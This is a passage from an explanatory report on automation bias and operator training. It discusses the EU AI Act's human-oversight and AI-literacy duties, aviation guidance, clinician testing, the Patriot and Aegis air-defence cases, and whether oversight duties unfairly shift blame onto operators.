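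An employer can estimate whether the extra effort is worth it. If a clinician sees 200 alerts in a shift and each forced decision takes 20 seconds, the procedure takes about 67 minutes. If it reduces the number of wrong alerts the clinician accepts from six to four, each avoided error takes about 33 minutes. That is reasonable when the error could kill a patient, but wasteful when it would cause only a minor inconvenience. Limiting the procedure to high-risk drugs would save most of that time. Limiting it to low-confidence alerts would also save time, but would miss the aid's high-confidence errors.

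Making operators accountable is another way to encourage checking without adding a step to each decision. In their simulator experiment, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable professional pilots were for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

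Similarly, Skitka's students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been describing how they had worked rather than why. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000, *Accountability and automation bias*) did reduce errors by making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots may respond less to such an instruction because they already expect to answer for what they do.

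Accountability can also make automation bias worse. If a hospital asks doctors for an explanation only when they overrule the aid, agreeing is the safest choice for them, because they can blame the system if its recommendation was wrong. The hospital could instead review a random sample of decisions, including those where the doctor followed the aid, and ask what the doctor checked. It would need a record made at the time, since the pilots' false memories suggest that a doctor could sincerely describe a check that never happened.

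## What do regulators and safety-critical industries require operators to be taught?

Employers choose some of what operators are taught, and regulators, professional bodies or military commands prescribe the rest. Most of the prescribed rules concern the task and the system's limits. The European Union's AI Act is unusual because it also names automation bias, but the article that does so does not apply yet.

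### The EU AI Act

The Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure and medical devices. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. If a company sells a program that reads scans and a hospital uses it, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. (The Act uses "operator" for organisations like these. Here, the word still means the radiologist.)

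The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of the Act in July 2026. The table shows the duties most relevant to training, based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Now |
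| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that give the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that affect it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14(4) | Provider | Enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

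These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those in critical infrastructure and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even then, the duties will not cover some systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies to a whole type and model, including new copies, so a private hospital could buy a new copy of an old scan-reading program in 2029 and neither duty would apply.

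Article 14(4) covers two of the three kinds of learning. Its first point, on the system's "capacities and limitations", depends on what the provider knows and writes down in the instructions required by Article 13. If the provider knows that a program is right for 99% of scans from one scanner but only 59% from another, it should say so in the instructions. The instructions go to the hospital, so a radiologist will learn about the lower accuracy only if the hospital passes the information on.

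The Act requires only that people be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak goal, since a provider might argue that a standing reminder on the screen meets it. Such a reminder had no effect in Skitka's flight simulation, where even students who had learned about the bias still made many errors.

Article 26(2) requires overseers to be competent, which implies that they must know the task, since someone who can't read scans is hardly competent to oversee a program that reads them. But the article does not say what the training must contain or how the hospital should test competence. Neither Article 26(2) nor Article 14(4) sets a maximum error rate for the person who oversees the system.

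Article 4 applies to AI systems in general and requires less. Organisations previously had to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, but now they only have to support its development and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union explained that strict duties did not suit every organisation and were a burden, particularly for smaller companies. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations will need to document their training but not certify each person's competence.

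That makes compliance easy to check, but a record of attendance is weak evidence of how someone will respond to wrong advice. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed recommendations still lowered the scores of physicians who had been trained to use AI, yet a hospital that offered the same course could probably show that it had supported AI literacy.

Technical standards may make the high-risk duties more specific. A draft European standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as covering all sectors and intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a test for radiologists or grid operators would probably have to come from their own professions.

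The Act requires a procedure as well as training for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for some uses, including policing and border control. In Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member brought no benefit, but the two people shared the work. Separate checks should help more, unless both people see the system's answer first and go along with it.

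The high-risk duties have not started, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work. The Act will at least create records that researchers could use. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A radiologist who uses a program 20 times a day would see 2,500 cases in six months, or about 125 working days. If the program makes one error in 1,000 cases, the radiologist would see two or three errors, which is far too few to judge one person. A hospital with 40 radiologists would have about 100 errors to study, but it would also need to record what the radiologists decided and whether they were right, which the program's logs may not show.

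### Manual flying and monitoring in aviation

On 1 June 2009, ice on Air France flight 447 made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and it crashed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how many alerts in quick succession made it hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening. The accident also raised concern that automation designed to protect pilots from mistakes was eroding their skills.

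The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued several safety alerts and advisory circulars to try to prevent this loss of skill, according to Vaishya and Vaish. It advises airlines that pilots need to maintain their skill in controlling the flight path by hand, stay mentally involved and keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable. This advice does not bind airlines as regulations do.

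A reasonableness check can be simple. An airliner usually needs about three nautical miles to descend 1,000 feet, so a pilot who has to lose 30,000 feet should start about 90 miles out. If the flight computer calculates 60 miles, the pilot has a reason to look for a wrong entry. The check also gives the pilot practice in predicting the flight path.

The guidance therefore covers the task and, through monitoring, some of the system's limits. It warns pilots against passive trust, but a warning does not show them how often they personally miss an error.

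What pilots need to know about a system's limits also depends on the manufacturer. Kahn and colleagues explain that Airbus automation blocks control inputs that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, while Boeing's generally warns pilots but lets them override it. A pilot who moves from one to the other has to learn a different division of authority. Retraining is expensive, which may be one reason some airlines fly only one type of aircraft.

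Airlines test competence more directly than most employers by having pilots fly emergencies in a simulator. But Casner and colleagues' 2013 experiment suggests that a pilot can pass a predictable check and still struggle with the same emergency when it comes unexpectedly.

That experiment did not compare airlines that follow the FAA's guidance with airlines that don't, so it doesn't show whether the guidance works. Advice to practise may also have little effect if airlines give pilots few opportunities to do so. Hardly any of the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' 2014 study still practised fully manual flying.

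The EU's AI Act affects civil aviation indirectly. Under EU law, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, while considering the sector's technical features and leaving its existing authorities in place. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares many of those rules, but its proposals on AI do not bind airlines until the Commission adopts them, and its own guidance is not binding law. A European airline therefore has to look to aviation rules, not Article 14(4) of the Act, to find out what its pilots must learn about AI.

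### Testing clinicians with and without AI

Medicine has long tested people on the task itself, but tests of how they work with AI are still mostly proposals. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act's duties on oversight and competence start only in August 2028. Until then, a European hospital's main training duty under the Act is Article 4, which requires no test.

Vaishya and Vaish propose a set of tests for trainee surgeons that would cover all three kinds of learning. The assessments without AI would test trainees' skill at the task. A separate examination would cover what the AI can do and where it fails. Trainees would also work through cases in which the AI and an expert disagree, and would explain in writing how the AI had changed their decisions, or why it had not.

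Of these, the cases with disagreement are probably the best test of automation bias, because they show what trainees do when the advice is wrong. A written account depends on introspection, which is less reliable. But a fair test would need many cases. If a trainee accepts three out of ten wrong recommendations, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 65%. The examiners would also have to include correct recommendations, as in a reliance drill.

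The tests would be especially useful if they affected what trainees may do. For example, a hospital could let trainees use the AI's treatment plans only after they have shown they can plan treatment without it. Nobody has yet tested whether this would make patients safer, and it would delay a good aid for the people who may need it most.

### Patriot and Aegis

The armed forces can control their operators' training more closely than a hospital can. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems to argue that an organisation's rules can make automation bias more or less likely. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down with guided missiles. They have similar modes. In the most manual mode, a person decides whether a target is a friend or an enemy. In the most automatic, the system fires at any target that meets set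 criteria unless a person stops it.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a target, and can do so manually even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills and neglected judgement | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment may fail |
| Fatal errors | Misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents in 2003; three people died | Crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; nearly 300 people died |

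The Army had this preference because a ballistic missile may hit before a person can decide what to do. But in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person made a commission error by confirming the attack on a target that the system had misidentified. The mode required a human decision, but according to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot crews had come to react fast and trust the system.

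The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error in 1988. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. People can therefore have correct information from a system and still act on what they expect to see.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisational choices shape automation bias, and the Patriot case supports this. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. Doctrine that favours speed, training that consists of drills, and a system's good reputation from an earlier war could all plausibly lead a crew to confirm whatever the system indicates.

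Two cases can't show how much the doctrine mattered. The Army and Navy had different missions, and the incidents were 15 years apart. Fast missiles may have influenced both the doctrine and the errors, because they give an army a reason to automate and leave its crews less time to notice mistakes. The services also differed in staffing and training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of doctrine.

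The number of accidents is no better a guide to which approach is safer. If Patriot crews had assessed ten times as many aircraft as Aegis crews, their two fatal misclassifications would mean a lower error rate than the Navy's one. The researchers also chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so they left out occasions when an operator under either doctrine corrected the system.

The Navy's training manual dates from 1991, so it does not show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier. It also instructed sailors to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft did not give the correct identification signal. Sailors could therefore learn to distrust the equipment without becoming slower to fire.

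Kahn and colleagues say certification is one way organisations can build in bias, but their comparison does not describe how either service tests a crew before it may use the weapon. A stronger study would follow one service before and after it changed its training, and count both correct and incorrect decisions in similar exercises. The system could misidentify simulated targets at unpredictable moments, which would test the behaviour that went wrong in 2003 without waiting for another accident.

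More narrowly, the two cases show that requiring human approval does not guarantee an independent human judgement, and that human judgement can be wrong even when it is preferred.

### Do these duties shift the blame to operators?

Critics object that requiring operators to be trained and to oversee a system can make them responsible for faults its designers should have removed. If a program misreads a scan and the radiologist agrees with it, the provider can cite the warning in its instructions and the hospital can cite its training records. The radiologist then has to explain the error, despite having had the least influence over the program.

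In the British Post Office scandal, which did not involve AI, a faulty accounting system reported missing money at local post offices, and 736 of the people who ran them were wrongfully prosecuted. Kahn and colleagues consider it a case of automation bias, because those in charge believed the system despite substantial evidence against it. The harmful bias was theirs rather than the operators', and more operator training would not have corrected the accounts.

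A milder form of the problem occurs on the roads. Kahn and colleagues cite transport researcher David Zipper, who criticises the widespread claim that 94% of American crashes are due solely to human error. The claim implies that only road users could have prevented those crashes, but when a driver looks away from the road, the car may have made it easy to do so.

The AI Act addresses part of the objection by making human oversight only one of several requirements. Providers must also manage risks and make their systems accurate and robust. The Act says that oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after providers meet the other requirements. Providers also can't avoid these duties by having a person approve the output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

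However, the Act gives providers some room to pass this work on to deployers. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A warning in the instructions is usually cheaper than a redesign, but whether it would be enough will depend on the risk and on how strictly authorities interpret the requirement that the measures match that risk.

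American regulators can treat predictable misuse as a design fault. The road safety regulator NHTSA examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added checks and more prominent alerts, and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

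The update included no training or test, and drivers could skip the written summary. Kahn and colleagues said in November 2024 that the update's effectiveness was not yet clear, and NHTSA had opened a new investigation that April. But NHTSA had at least asked the manufacturer to change the car as well as asking drivers to be more careful. The AI Act's deployer duties would not help here because they exclude personal, non-professional use.

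There is also a philosophical reply, which limits when an operator can fairly take the blame. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies.
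- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep their attention on the work.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. A radiologist does not meet all three if she can't overrule the program, has no way to know that it fails on the new scanner, or can't stay attentive because of how the hospital arranges the work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, the oversight will fail however conscientious the supervisor is.

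Training mainly improves the second condition. Article 26(2) also requires authority and support, and Article 14(4) requires the ability to overrule and stop the system. Neither limits how long someone may watch a screen or how many systems one person may supervise, though both could affect attention, so an employer could meet the training requirement and still create a job that nobody can do well.

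The conditions are a philosophical proposal, not a legal defence, so courts, professional bodies and employers may still hold an operator responsible. Vaishya and Vaish state that a surgeon remains responsible for a decision even if an AI system recommended the wrong operation. Holding surgeons responsible encourages them to check the system's recommendations, but it seems fair only if they had the time and information to do so.

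One way to divide responsibility more fairly is to measure how many errors trained operators catch, and to do so before anyone relies on them as a safeguard. Suppose a program makes ten dangerous errors in 1,000 cases and its provider assumes that operators will catch nine. If a test shows that they catch only three, seven errors will get through instead of one. Boeing's hazard assessment of MCAS also relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes and a third incident responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

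Sterz and colleagues report that critics of human oversight want this kind of evidence before a law or organisation relies on it. The test would have to present unexpected errors to ordinary operators working under normal time pressure. If most of them miss the same error, retraining or punishing an operator who missed it with a real patient is unlikely to make the next patient much safer. The provider would need to correct the program or add another safeguard, and the hospital might have to stop using the program for those cases until then.
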